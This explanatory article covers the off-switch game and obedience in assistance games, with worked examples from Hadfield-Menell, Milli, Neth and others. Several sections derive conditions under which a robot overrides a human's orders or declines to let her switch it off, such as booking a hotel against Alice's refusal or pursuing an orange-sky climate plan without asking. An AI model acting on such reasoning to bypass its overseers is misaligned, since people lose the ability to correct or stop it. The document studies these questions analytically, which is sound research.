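# Obedience and preference inference in robots that learn from imperfect humans

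## A robot that takes orders and learns what its user wants

Most machines that take orders simply carry them out, but a robot can also treat each order as evidence of what the person wants. Over many orders, it may build a better picture of the person's interests than any single order gives. People sometimes give orders that do not serve their interests, because they are in a hurry, make a mistake or do not know enough. Researchers in artificial intelligence have built mathematical models of such robots to work out when obeying serves the person.

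*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the problem with a self-driving car. If the owner tries to take over because she thinks the car is going too fast in the snow, the car should let her. If a child switches on manual driving by accident, the car should not hand over control. Both request the same thing, but only the owner's request is a good guide to the interest of the person making it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives a starker example, in which a car drives an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The paper considers it irresponsible to show the toddler a big red off switch, because a toddler can hardly judge what is wrong with the driving. It adds that this argument would not apply to an adult with a physical disability.

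A car that handles these cases well needs to estimate both what the person wants and how reliably their orders express it.

### Working back from behaviour to wants

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which behaviour earns the most numerical reward. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from behaviour and looks for the reward that would explain it. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, posed the problem for behaviour that is already optimal. Milli and colleagues apply inverse reinforcement learning to a person's orders. In their model, every action has measurable features, such as a car's speed or its distance from the vehicle ahead, and the reward is a weighted sum of these features. The person acts on the weights, called the reward parameters (θ), and the robot has to infer them.

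The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) contrasts this method with imitation, using the example of an expert who shows routes through a city. An imitator learns which way the expert turned at each junction. A program that infers the reward learns what the expert wanted, such as short trips or quiet streets, and can apply that preference to roads the expert never drove. Rawat and Rust (2026) write in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the largest published application they know of is a model of this kind, fitted to 110 million Google Maps trips. Its recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24 percent.

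Many different rewards explain the same behaviour. Rawat and Rust give the trivial example of scoring each action by the logarithm of how often the person takes it. These scores fit the person's behaviour perfectly, but need not reflect what the person cares about. Rewards that fit equally well in familiar surroundings can lead to different actions once the surroundings change. A robot can therefore predict its owner's orders very well and still be wrong about what she would want somewhere new, which matters a good deal if the robot may disobey her.

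### How reliably people choose

To get from orders to wants, the robot needs a rule for how wants produce orders. The simplest is the *rational human*, who always orders the action with the highest value under θ. Nobody is like that, so most of the models use a *noisily rational human*, who chooses better options more often and errs mostly when little is at stake. The probability of choosing an option is proportional to exp(value/β), where β is the noise level. At β = 0 the person is perfectly rational; as β grows, the choices become random. (Many papers use the letter β for the inverse, so that a high figure there means a more rational person.)

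If two options are worth 3 and 1, a person with β = 1 picks the better one with probability e³/(e³ + e¹), or 20.1/22.8, which is 88 percent. At β = 4 the exponents become 3/4 and 1/4, and the probability falls to 62 percent. For a given β, the probability depends only on the gap between the values, here 2, and the table shows how it changes with the gap. The last column is for a *constant-error human*, who picks the worse option 5 percent of the time regardless of the gap.

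| Gap in value | Noisily rational, β = 1 | Noisily rational, β = 4 | Constant error of 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 55% | 51% | 95% |
| 2 | 88% | 62% | 95% |
| 10 | 99.995% | 92% | 95% |

The constant-error human comes from an assumption used in practice. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) paid contractors to compare pairs of short video clips of simulated robots and Atari games, and fitted a reward to the answers. They modified the exponential rule by assuming a 10 percent chance that the rater answers at random, reasoning that raters make some errors however large the difference between the clips. Half of the random answers are right by luck, so the error rate in their model never falls below 5 percent.

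The choice between these two models of error changes how the robot should interpret an order when the stakes are high. At a gap of 10 and β = 1, a noisily rational person is about 22,000 times as likely to order the better action as the worse one, so a robot that disagrees with the order should conclude that it has misjudged the person. With the constant-error human, the ratio is 19 to 1, and a confident robot may reasonably suspect a mistake. Between two options, the noisily rational human's average loss never exceeds about 0.28 times β, because errors become rarer as the gap grows, while the constant-error human's average loss grows in proportion to the gap.

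Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, derive the exponential rule for a person who settles for options that are good enough on average. It is the distribution that assumes the least about the person beyond that. The rule also has a long history in psychology and economics, and it remains the standard model in reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method by which developers train chatbots on people's ratings. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) notes that developers usually fix a single noise level for all the feedback. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) grants that the rule is useful but holds that inferring people's values accurately requires richer models of how they fall short of rationality.

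Economists arrived at the same formula from a different premise. In the models that Rawat and Rust survey, the person always takes the best option, but her choices look random because the observer cannot see everything that makes it best. Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning instead treats the randomness as error. The difference matters for obedience because the same orders can fit either account. Overriding an owner's odd order may help her if the order is an error, but if she has seen something that the car's sensors missed, overriding it discards information that the car lacked.

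### What one order tells the robot

The robot's *posterior* is its probability distribution over what the person wants after accounting for the evidence. Suppose 30 percent of a car's buyers prefer to go slowly in snow, 70 percent prefer to keep their speed, and each buyer values the preferred speed 2 more than the other. Before receiving any order, the car assigns a probability of 0.30 to its owner being cautious.

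The owner now orders the robot to slow down. At β = 1, a cautious owner gives that order with probability 0.88, and an owner who prefers speed gives it by mistake with probability 0.12. Bayes' rule multiplies each starting probability by the matching figure, giving 0.30 × 0.88 = 0.264 and 0.70 × 0.12 = 0.084, then rescales the results to add up to one. The probability that the owner is cautious rises from 0.30 to 0.76. A second order to slow down raises it to 0.96. If the owner's choices are noisier, at β = 4, the first order raises the estimate only from 0.30 to 0.41. An accidental press by a child has almost nothing to do with what anyone wants, so it should hardly change the estimate.

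Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning does the same calculation over whole reward functions instead of two types of owner. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is a recent example. A robot can also learn from evidence other than instructions. Jeon and colleagues show how it can learn from being switched off. The person could have let it carry on, so the robot should infer that she probably preferred stopping there to what it was about to do.

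### A game with one shared reward

So far the robot has only watched and inferred. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) puts the person and the robot into one model, now usually called an *assistance game*. Both act in the same world and receive the same reward, which depends on θ. The human knows θ and the robot does not, though both know how likely each value of θ was at the start. The shared reward is the human's, so a robot that infers from watching someone in the morning that she wants coffee should fetch it for her, not want some itself.

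The paper proves that there is an optimal pair of strategies in which the robot's behaviour depends only on the current situation and its posterior, so the robot can forget individual orders once it has learned from them. It also shows that the person has a reason to teach the robot. In one example, a human makes two items, paperclips or staples in any mix, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose she values a paperclip at 0.52 and a staple at 0.48. Working alone, she would make two paperclips. A robot that takes this choice at face value, and that started with no leaning either way, concludes that she strongly prefers paperclips and makes 90 of them, worth 46.8 to her. If she instead makes one of each, she gives up 0.04 on her own items, but the robot infers that she is close to indifferent and makes 50 of each, worth 50. A robot that dismissed this choice as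 a mistake would misjudge her preferences.

For years researchers could solve these games only in toy settings, with around ten possible goals or fewer. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant to help build houses in the video game Minecraft, with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. In one illustration, the assistant builds the walls too tall and the human breaks a single block. The assistant treats this correction as information about the whole house and removes the rest of the extra blocks.

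### Three robots and two questions

Three kinds of robot recur in this research. The *obedient robot* carries out every order. The *estimating robot* uses all the orders so far to estimate what the person most probably wants, then does whatever is best on that estimate, even if the latest order was different. The *deferring robot* decides case by case whether to ask. If it asks, it proposes an action and takes it only if the human says yes. Otherwise, it acts on its own judgement or does nothing. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues study the deferring robot in the off-switch game, where the human says no by switching the robot off. Milli and colleagues define *obedience* as the probability that the robot carries out the order. An *override* occurs when the robot does something other than what the human ordered or would have decided.

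In the example of the car in the snow, the three robots respond differently when the owner orders the car to speed up after two orders to slow down. At β = 1, the new order cancels one of the old ones, and the car's estimate of the probability that she is cautious falls from 0.96 to 0.76. The obedient robot speeds up. The estimating robot stays slow, which it estimates is worth 0.76 × 2 − 0.24 × 2, or about 1.04 more than obeying. The deferring robot can propose to stay slow and wait for her answer. If her answer is a fresh choice, as reliable as the earlier ones, asking is worth about 1.28 more than obeying, so it is also better than staying slow without asking. With these numbers, asking is the best option unless the car is more than 88 percent sure of what she prefers, which is also how often she picks correctly.

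All of this depends on the car's model of the owner, so the problem of obedience has two parts: determining when overriding an order helps the person and when the robot wrongly predicts that it will.

Suppose the owner's noise level is actually 4 but the car assumes it is 1. The same three orders then justify a probability of only 0.41 that she is cautious. Staying slow makes her worse off by about 0.34 on average, while the car still calculates a gain of 1.04. The car cannot always infer the right noise level from her orders, because doubling both β and every value leaves the choice probabilities unchanged. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out that estimating the coefficient requires a reward function that the researchers already know. The car may also have a *misspecified model*, one that leaves out the truth. If she ordered more speed because she saw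 that the road ahead was clear, and the model does not include that possibility, further orders may not correct the car's error.

The danger remains even when the person is perfectly rational. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) have a human and a robot take turns placing blocks to build one of two shapes. At one point, putting a block at the side is the only best move for the shape the human wants, while the side and the top are equally good for the other shape. The robot assumes that she plays as if she were alone and that she picks at random between equally good moves, so a block at the side only doubles the odds of the right shape. If the robot began 70 percent sure of the wrong shape, it is still 54 percent sure after her move, and it completes that shape. A block on top would have made it certain of the wrong shape. Whenever the robot starts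 out more than two-thirds sure of the wrong shape, she cannot stop it at that point. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac instead propose a robot that expects her to choose moves partly to inform it, and this robot can work out the right shape from the same block.

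## Proofs for a single decision: when a robot should let a fallible human decide

The off-switch game reduces the problem of obedience to one proposed action and one chance for the human to stop it. The robot proposes an action, such as booking a hotel room, whose value to the human is U, which may be negative. The human knows U, but the robot has only a posterior distribution over it.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues allow the robot three moves. It can act at once, which gives the human a reward of U, or switch itself off, which gives her 0. It can also defer to her, in which case she gets U if she lets the action go ahead and 0 if she switches the robot off. As in any assistance game, the robot shares her reward, so it has no separate incentive to stay on.

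The off-switch game lets the robot choose whether the human can switch it off. Dylan Hadfield-Menell explained on the podcast AXRP (2021) that the game is meant to measure the robot's incentive to accept oversight, so the robot needs a way to avoid it. Acting at once represents anything that takes the decision away from the human, from disabling the switch to not asking. *The Oversight Game* (2025) extends the choice to many steps and includes the off-switch game as a special case, but its robot asks because of rewards it has learned, not because it is unsure what the human wants.

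### The incentive to defer

Let π(U) be the probability that the human allows an action worth U. If the robot defers, she receives U with that probability and 0 otherwise, so deferring is worth E[π(U)U], where E stands for the average over the robot's posterior. Without asking, the robot can act, which is worth E[U], or switch off, which is worth 0, and it will pick the better of the two. The incentive to defer is the difference:

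D = E[π(U)U] − max(E[U], 0)

When D is positive the robot should ask, and when D is negative it expects to serve her better by deciding alone.

Now suppose the human is rational, so she allows the action when U is at least 0 and stops it otherwise. If the robot asks her, she gets U when U is positive and 0 when it is not. This is always at least as much as she would get if the robot acted (U) or switched off (0). Asking therefore cannot be worse on average than either alternative, so D is never negative. D is positive as long as the robot sees some chance that the action is good and some chance that it is bad.

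We can calculate D by splitting the average of U into two parts. Let G be the expected gain, the average of U with every bad outcome counted as 0. Let L be the expected loss, the average size of the losses with every good outcome counted as 0. Then E[U] = G − L. Deferring to a rational human is worth G, because she stops all the losses. So D = G − max(G − L, 0), which is the smaller of G and L. A robot that would otherwise have acted gains L by deferring, and one that would otherwise have switched off gains G.

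*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) works through an example from Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the off-switch paper. An assistant called Rob is considering an expensive hotel for Alice, and thinks its value to her is equally likely to be anywhere between −40 and 60. She has a 60 percent chance of liking it, by 30 on average, so G is 18. She has a 40 percent chance of disliking it, by 20 on average, so L is 8. Booking outright is worth 10 and asking is worth 18. If Rob instead puts the value between −10 and 90, booking outright is worth 40 and asking 40.5. Rob should still ask, but gains only 0.5 by doing so.

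Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their proof to a theorem that free information never makes a decision worse on average. Neth objects that this theorem needs strong assumptions, namely that the agent maximises expected value and is certain it will update its beliefs correctly. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst case may sensibly refuse free information. The objection is weaker if Alice's answer takes effect automatically, because asking a rational Alice is then at least as good as the alternatives for every possible value of U, so even a very cautious robot should ask her. The objection does apply to a robot that hears her answer and then decides again for itself.

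### Certain robots and random humans

Suppose the robot is certain that the action is worth exactly u. There is nothing left to average over, and D becomes π(u)u − max(u, 0). Taking the two signs of u separately:

- if u is positive, D = −u(1 − π(u))
- if u is negative, D = −|u|π(u)

The human's probability of error is 1 − π(u) for a good action, which she might wrongly stop, and π(u) for a bad one, which she might wrongly allow. In both cases, D is −|u| times that probability. A robot that is certain of u therefore does worse by asking a human who might get the decision wrong, and is indifferent about asking one who cannot.

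Hadfield-Menell and colleagues state as a corollary that deferring is optimal for a robot that is certain of U if and only if the human is rational. The formula printed with the corollary appears to have its two cases swapped. As printed, it would make D zero or more for every human, so a robot that is certain of U would have no reason to avoid asking any of them. The corollary follows if the cases are switched back.

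Hadfield-Menell told AXRP that if a robot had set up its inference correctly and had really removed its uncertainty, there would be no need for an off switch. But a robot can also be certain because of its design. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) simulated 1,000 people, each of whom gave the robot 30 noisy comparisons between options. When the robot kept only the single best-fitting estimate of a person's preferences, as an ordinary neural network would, it never deferred. When it kept a posterior, even a rough one, it deferred in some cases, with little difference between the three methods used to calculate the posterior.

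A robot has a positive reason to defer only if it is unsure about U and the human's answer depends on U. If the human allows the action with a fixed probability p, regardless of U, asking is worth pE[U]. This value lies between 0 and E[U], so it never exceeds the larger of the two. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues liken this kind of off switch to a lightning strike. They compare the result with an earlier model of the shutdown problem, in which a designer could at best make a robot indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off.

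### A human who errs at a constant rate

Real people fall between the rational human and the lightning strike. The simplest case is the constant-error human, who gives the wrong answer with probability e. She lets through a fraction 1 − e of the expected gain and a fraction e of the expected loss, so asking her is worth (1 − e)G − eL. A robot that would otherwise act expects G − L. Subtracting one from the other gives

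D = (1 − e)L − eG

Here (1 − e)L is the expected loss she prevents by stopping bad actions, and eG is the expected gain she forgoes by stopping good ones. The robot should defer if and only if (1 − e)L > eG, or equivalently e < L/(L + G). If the robot would otherwise switch off, G and L change places.

If the hotel is worth between −40 and 60, the limit is 8/26, so Rob should ask Alice as long as she errs less than about 31 percent of the time. If it is worth between −10 and 90, the limit is 0.5/41, or about 1.2 percent, the figure that Neth reports. Rob's confidence that Alice would like the hotel rises only from 60 to 90 percent between the two cases, but the error rate that Rob can tolerate falls by a factor of 25. This is because a bad hotel is both less likely and less bad in the second case, and the expected gain from a good one is more than twice as large.

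Suppose Alice errs 2 percent of the time and Rob holds the more confident view. Asking her and following her answer is worth 39.68, slightly less than the 40 from booking outright. Neth points out that Rob would still be willing to listen to her if Rob could decide afterwards. If she says no, Bayes' rule leaves a 16 percent chance that she would like the hotel. But she would gain 45 on average if she liked it and lose only 5 if she didn't, so booking is still worth about 2.8, and Rob would book it against her answer.

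By the same reasoning, for any robot that would otherwise act, D also equals the probability that she says no multiplied by how bad the robot would expect the action to be after she refuses. If the robot would still expect a good outcome after she refuses, D is negative. So the robot lets her decide only when it would have obeyed her refusal anyway.

Neth's argument does not depend on an error rate of 1 or 2 percent, which may sound pessimistic for a question about hotels. L/(L + G) can be as small as one likes, so for any error rate above zero there is a degree of confidence at which the robot stops asking. If that confidence is justified, Alice is better off not being asked. But D comes from the robot's own posterior, so a negative D shows only that the robot *expects* asking to hurt her. The game was attractive because designers did not have to specify people's preferences exactly, because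 a robot that was unsure would ask. Once people make mistakes, designers have to get the robot's starting beliefs right, which Neth presumes is just as hard. He borrows another of Russell's examples, a plan to stop climate change that would permanently turn the sky orange. A robot that is confident enough in the plan, and doubtful enough about people's answers, goes ahead without asking.

### What judgement adds and what corrections cost

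Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give a more general formula for the value of asking the human when the robot's belief about U is normal, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. A standard identity for normal variables states that E[U·f(U)] = μE[f(U)] + σ²E[f′(U)], where f is a smooth function and f′ is its slope. Substituting π for f shows that asking the human is worth μE[π] + σ²E[π′].

It remains to subtract max(μ, 0). If μ is positive, that leaves σ²E[π′] − μ(1 − E[π]), and 1 − E[π] is the probability that she stops the action. If μ is negative, it leaves σ²E[π′] − |μ|E[π], and E[π] is the probability that she allows it. In both cases the probability is that of a *correction*, meaning that she overrules what the robot would have done by itself. So

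D = σ²E[π′] − |μ|Pr(correction)

The term |μ|Pr(correction) is the expected loss if her corrections came at random, since each would replace the robot's best guess with an alternative that the robot expects to be worse by |μ|. The term σ²E[π′] is the expected gain from her corrections depending on U. The slope π′ measures how much more likely she is to allow an action as its value rises, so the gain is larger when her answers respond sharply to U. The gain also grows with the robot's variance σ², because a robot that already knows U learns little from her judgement. If μ is 0, random corrections would cause no expected loss, so the robot should ask anyone whose answers are better than chance.

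For the noisily rational human, the average slope is E[π(1 − π)]/β. A high noise level β reduces it. The slope is also small when the person is almost certain to give one particular answer, because the robot gains little from asking when it can already predict the answer.

The credit σ²E[π′] equals the covariance between U and Alice's probability of allowing the action. Written with the covariance, the formula holds for any belief, normal or not. For a rational Alice and the hotel worth −40 to 60, the covariance is 12. Random corrections would lose 10 × 0.4 = 4, and subtracting this from 12 gives the same D of 8 as before.

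To see where deferring stops paying, suppose the human perceives U with a normal error of standard deviation τ, and allows the action if what she perceives is positive. She behaves much like a noisily rational human, with the advantage of an exact formula. Benavoli and colleagues derive the value of deferring to such a person. Writing s for √(σ² + τ²), φ for the standard normal density and Φ for the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a given point, their result gives

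D = (σ²/s)φ(μ/s) − |μ|Φ(−|μ|/s)

The table sets μ = 1, so the robot expects the action to be worth 1. Only the ratios between μ, σ and τ matter, so an action with an expected worth of 10, and with σ and τ also ten times as large, would have the same thresholds in proportion.

| Human's noise τ | Her error rate when the action is worth 1 | D at σ = 2 | D at σ = 1 | D at σ = 0.5 | Deferring stops paying below σ = | Robot's probability, at that σ, that the action is good |
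|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (rational) | 0% | 0.396 | 0.083 | 0.004 | never | – |
| 0.25 | 0.003% | 0.390 | 0.076 | −0.001 | 0.52 | 97% |
| 0.5 | 2.3% | 0.374 | 0.054 | −0.027 | 0.74 | 91% |
| 1 | 16% | 0.318 | −0.020 | −0.126 | 1.07 | 82% |
| 2 | 31% | 0.168 | −0.166 | −0.271 | 1.54 | 74% |

When σ is 2, the robot should ask everyone in the table, including the person who errs 31 percent of the time on an action worth 1. When σ is 0.5, it should ask only the rational human. Making the human four times as precise only about halves the σ below which the robot should stop asking.

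At σ = 1, noise lowers D mainly by making the human stop the action more often. Replacing a rational human with one whose noise is 1 reduces the credit for judgement only from 0.242 to 0.220, but it raises the chance that she stops the action from 16 to 24 percent. Since the robot expects the action to be worth 1, the extra refusals lower D by about 0.08, which together with the smaller credit makes D negative.

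The toddler riding alone to preschool belongs in the bottom row of the table, and σ is low too, since the car has little doubt that it should drive safely to the school. An attentive adult in the same seat would belong several rows higher, but not every adult would. On the podcast, Hadfield-Menell described a driver who has to take over from a self-driving car at short notice. While she works out what is happening, her effective noise level may be so high that the car's best guess serves her better.

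### Any belief and any pattern of error

Normal beliefs and a neat curve of errors are convenient, but people and robots need not fit either. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, drop both assumptions and describe the decision by five numbers:

- the probability that the action is good
- its average value when it is good
- its average value when it is bad
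- r₊, the probability that the human allows the action when it is good
- r₋, the probability that she stops it when it is bad

The first of these multiplied by the second is G. The probability that the action is bad, multiplied by the average size of the loss, is L. If the robot asks, the human keeps a share r₊ of the gain and lets through a share 1 − r₋ of the loss, so asking is worth r₊G − (1 − r₋)L. That is also the advantage of asking over switching off. Compared with acting, the advantage is

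r₋L − (1 − r₊)G

and D is the smaller of the two. (The printed theorem has r₋ in the value of asking where 1 − r₋ belongs, although its proof has the right term. The condition printed for preferring to act contains a slip as well.)

A single error rate hides the difference between mistaken approvals and mistaken refusals. For the hotel worth −10 to 90, G is 40.5 and L is 0.5. If Alice never approves a hotel she would dislike but turns down 5 percent of those she would like, D is 0.5 − 2.025, or about −1.5, and Rob should not ask. If she instead approves every hotel she would like and half of those she would dislike, D is 0.25, and Rob should ask. When a robot would have acted anyway, a mistaken yes leads to the same outcome as not asking, whereas a mistaken no loses the value of a good action. The robot's calculation therefore favours people who approve too readily over people who refuse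 too readily, which is an awkward property in a model of an off switch.

Wängberg and colleagues model an erring human as someone who randomly either maximises or minimises her utility. Benavoli and colleagues find the minimising human counterintuitive, but with only two options this assumption does not make the calculation wrong, because a person who fails to pick the better option has picked the worse one. A bigger limitation is that the formulas multiply average error rates by average values. This is correct only if her chance of a mistake does not depend on how good or bad the action is, and for most people it surely does.

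### Mistakes about things that hardly matter

Suppose Alice tosses a coin whenever the hotel's value to her is within 5 of zero, and otherwise answers correctly. If the value is spread evenly from −10 to 90, she tosses the coin in 10 percent of cases and gets half of those wrong, so she errs 5 percent of the time. That is four times the 1.2 percent that Rob could tolerate from a human whose error rate is the same at every value. Yet her mistaken approvals cause an expected loss of only 0.0625, and her mistaken refusals forgo an expected gain of the same size. D is therefore 0.5 − 0.125, or 0.375, and Rob should ask her. If she instead erred 5 percent of the time at every value, D would be −1.55.

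Rob would get the wrong sign for D if he used her average error rates here. She allows 97.2 percent of the good hotels and stops 75 percent of the bad ones, and with those rates the five-number formula gives a D of −0.75. The formula values each hotel she wrongly refuses at 45, the average for a good hotel, but none of them is worth more than 5 to her. Weighting each decision by the gain or loss at stake fixes this. The formula is exact for any pattern of error if r₊ is the share of the expected gain that she keeps and r₋ is the share of the expected loss that she prevents.

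The noisily rational human errs similarly, though more smoothly. At β = 5, she gets this question wrong 6.3 percent of the time, and D is still about 0.18.

The difference between the two kinds of human grows with the stakes. If every possible value of U is multiplied by 100, so that the decision concerns a house instead of a hotel room, the limit L/(L + G) for the constant-error human stays the same, because G and L grow by the same factor. A robot that would not ask her about the hotel should not ask her about the house either. For the noisily rational human, multiplying the values by 100 has the same effect on her choices as dividing β by 100. She becomes nearly rational, and D approaches the smaller of the new G and L, which is positive. So whenever the robot sees some chance that the action is good and some chance that it is bad, there is a level of stakes above which it should defer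 to the noisily rational human.

A robot that is certain of U still has no reason to defer to a noisily rational human, but it gains very little by refusing. If it is sure that an action is worth 10 and β is 1, the human's error probability is 0.000045, so asking lowers the robot's expected payoff by 10 times that, or less than a thousandth of a point. If the human instead has a constant error rate of 5 percent, asking about the same action lowers the expected payoff by half a point.

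### Why designers cannot simply add uncertainty

Since D rises with σ, a designer can strengthen a robot's incentive to defer by making it more uncertain. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues examine this with a designer who builds a robot for customers she has not met. She knows from market research how much customers in general value the robot's possible actions, and each customer also gives the robot a noisy hint of their own preferences. The designer can make the robot more uncertain by programming it to believe that the hints are noisier than they are. In the simulations, D rose with the robot's uncertainty, but the value the robot delivered to the customer was highest when its uncertainty matched the true posterior and fell beyond that point.

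Part of the loss comes from asking people who are likely to answer wrongly. Suppose a robot correctly believes an action is worth 1 with σ = 0.5, and the customer's noise τ is 1. The robot should act, which is worth 1. If the designer raises σ to 2 and changes nothing else, the robot calculates a D of 0.318 and asks. The true D is −0.126, so the customer receives 0.874 on average instead of 1.

A perfectly rational customer can lose too, because a robot that gives her hints too little weight may propose the wrong thing. Suppose customers value a quiet hotel at 10 on average and a lively one at 0, each with a standard deviation of 10. One customer's hints, which have a standard error of 5, put the quiet hotel at 0 and the lively one at 20. A robot that weighs the evidence correctly estimates her values at 2 for the quiet hotel and 16 for the lively one. It chooses the lively hotel, and D is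 almost zero. A robot programmed with a standard error of 30 stays close to the market research. It estimates 9 for the quiet hotel and 2 for the lively one, so it proposes the quiet one, with a D of about 0.87. The customer can refuse the quiet hotel, but refusing does not get her the lively one, and the proposal is worth only about 3 to her.

The more actions the robot can choose from, the more value the designer gives up for the same increase in D. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues infer that oversight will probably be harder to secure as a robot's decisions become more complex. They advise designers to represent the robot's uncertainty accurately, because an overconfident robot is hard to correct and an underconfident one is of little use.

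## Proofs for a robot that learns from orders: why it disobeys more over time

In the off-switch game, the robot starts with some belief about what the action is worth, and the source of that belief does not matter. A robot that works for the same person every day gets much of its belief from her orders. Milli and colleagues model this case with a robot that hears an order in every round, learns from it and then decides whether to carry it out. They prove that a robot with a correct model of the person should sometimes disobey her if she makes mistakes, and that in the long run it will carry out only the right orders.

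### The model

Each round has four steps:

1. The person and the robot see the current situation, including the features of every available action.
2. The person orders one of the actions.
3. The robot updates its posterior over θ, using the order it has just heard as well as all the earlier ones.
4. The robot takes any action it likes, and the person receives the reward.

Milli and colleagues call this a supervision POMDP. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a standard model of decisions in which something relevant is hidden, here θ. The robot never sees the reward, so it can learn only from orders. The person's orders depend on the situation and on θ but not on the past, so she does not change them because the robot disobeyed her earlier. Unlike the paperclip maker, she does not choose her orders to teach the robot.

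Besides obedience, Milli and colleagues measure the *autonomy advantage* (A), the expected reward from the robot's action minus the expected reward from the ordered one. The difference is zero when the robot obeys, so A can be positive only if the robot sometimes disobeys. A is negative if disobeying lowers the expected reward overall.

For their proofs, Milli and colleagues simplify the model by making each situation independent of the previous one and of what the robot did. In the full model, a car that takes the motorway will face different choices and hear different orders from one that takes the back roads, so it might accept a worse route today to hear more revealing orders tomorrow. With independent rounds, the robot does not face this trade-off and can do what is best now. The simplification also rules out lasting damage, because a bad override loses only one round's reward.

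Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, describes the simplified model as a modified contextual bandit. In an ordinary contextual bandit, a program sees a description of its options, picks one and learns from the reward. In the simplified model, the robot learns from the person's order instead.

### Why the best robot does at least as well as an obedient one

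The robot has to average each action's reward over its posterior. Since the reward is a weighted sum of features, with θ as the weights, its average is the same sum with average weights, so the expected reward of each action is what the action would earn if θ were equal to its posterior mean. The best robot therefore acts as if the posterior mean were the truth. (If the reward were not linear in θ, the robot would still maximise expected reward, but there might be no single value of θ that it could treat as the truth.)

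The ordered action is one of those the robot compares, so whatever orders it has heard, the action with the highest expected reward is worth at least as much as the ordered one. Averaging over all possible orders therefore gives an A of zero or more in every round. A is zero only if the order is always among the best actions according to the posterior mean.

The argument assumes that the rounds are independent. In the full model, the best robot still earns at least as much in total as an obedient one, because it could choose to obey every order. But it might earn less than the obedient one in some rounds.

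The guarantee is also an average over everyone the robot might work for. In the earlier example of the car, 30 percent of buyers are cautious, the gap in value is 2 and the noise level is 4. After one order to slow down, the best car is only 41 percent sure that its owner is cautious, so it never slows down in the first round. Owners who prefer speed gain 0.76 on average because the car ignores their mistaken orders to slow down, while cautious owners lose 1.24 because it ignores their correct ones. A is 0.155 across all buyers, but a cautious owner would be better off in that round with an obedient car.

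As Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, points out, the guarantee also requires the posterior to be correct.

### A person who is right 80 percent of the time

Suppose the car's buyers are evenly split between the two preferences. On every snowy trip the owner orders one of the two speeds, and 80 percent of the time it is the one she prefers. The preferred speed is worth 1 to her and the other is worth −1, so obeying gives her an average of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 per trip.

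Each order multiplies the odds in favour of the speed she ordered by 0.8/0.2, or 4. Opposite orders cancel out, so the car only has to count the orders for each speed and choose the one she has ordered more often. If the count is tied, both speeds have an expected worth of zero, and we assume the car obeys.

In round 1, the car has heard only one order and obeys it. In round 2, the new order either agrees with the first or produces a tie, so the car obeys again. The first override can come in round 3, when the first two orders agree and the third is different. There are two ways for this to happen:

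- She gives two right orders and then a wrong one, with probability 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.128. The override gains her 2, the difference between 1 and −1.
- She gives two wrong orders and then a right one, with probability 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.032. The override costs her 2.

The car therefore overrides 16 percent of third orders, and its obedience is 84 percent. One override in five is mistaken (0.032/0.16). A is 2 × 0.128 − 2 × 0.032 = 0.192. The same calculation for later rounds gives the following table.

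| Round | Obedience | Share of overrides that are mistaken | A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 100% | – | 0 |
| 3 | 84% | 20% | 0.192 |
| 4 | 89% | 6% | 0.192 |
| 5 | 81% | 12% | 0.284 |
| 6 | 85% | 4% | 0.284 |
| 7 | 81% | 7% | 0.333 |
| 21 | 80% | 0.2% | 0.398 |
| Limit | 80% | 0% | 0.4 |

Obedience fluctuates as it approaches 80 percent. It rises in round 4 because an even number of orders can tie, and the car breaks ties in the owner's favour. The car overrides the fourth order only if all three earlier orders were against it. A stays the same from round 3 to round 4, because a fourth order can turn a majority of two to one into a tie but cannot reverse it.

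For most owners, every override corrects a mistaken order. The robot overrides a right order only if the owner's wrong orders at some point outnumber her right ones by two. When right orders are four times as likely as wrong ones, the probability of this ever happening is (1/4)², or 1 in 16.

If both preferences are equally common at the start, the car should follow the majority of her orders for any owner who is right more than half the time, not just one who is right 80 percent of the time. Even an owner who is right 99 percent of the time can have her third order overridden, although this happens in only about 1 percent of third rounds.

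### What happens in the long run

In the example, A tends to 0.4, which is what the owner loses by being wrong 20 percent of the time. Milli and colleagues prove that, in general, if the robot's estimate of θ becomes correct, A tends to the average loss from the person's mistakes, and obedience tends to the share of her orders that are optimal.

Milli and colleagues' proof considers two cases in each round. If the estimate equals θ, the robot takes an optimal action and obeys every optimal order. Otherwise, the robot may lose reward, but the loss is bounded because rewards are bounded. The proof assumes that the probability that the estimate equals θ tends to 1, so the expected loss from the second case tends to 0. They call such an estimate "strongly consistent", though the term usually means only that the estimate converges to the truth.

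The assumption is reasonable if θ can take only a few values, such as cautious and not cautious, but too strong if θ is continuous. For example, a robot's estimate of how much its owner values quiet may keep getting closer to the true value without ever reaching it, in which case the probability that the two are equal stays at zero. Hadfield-Menell's thesis repeats the theorem with the same assumption.

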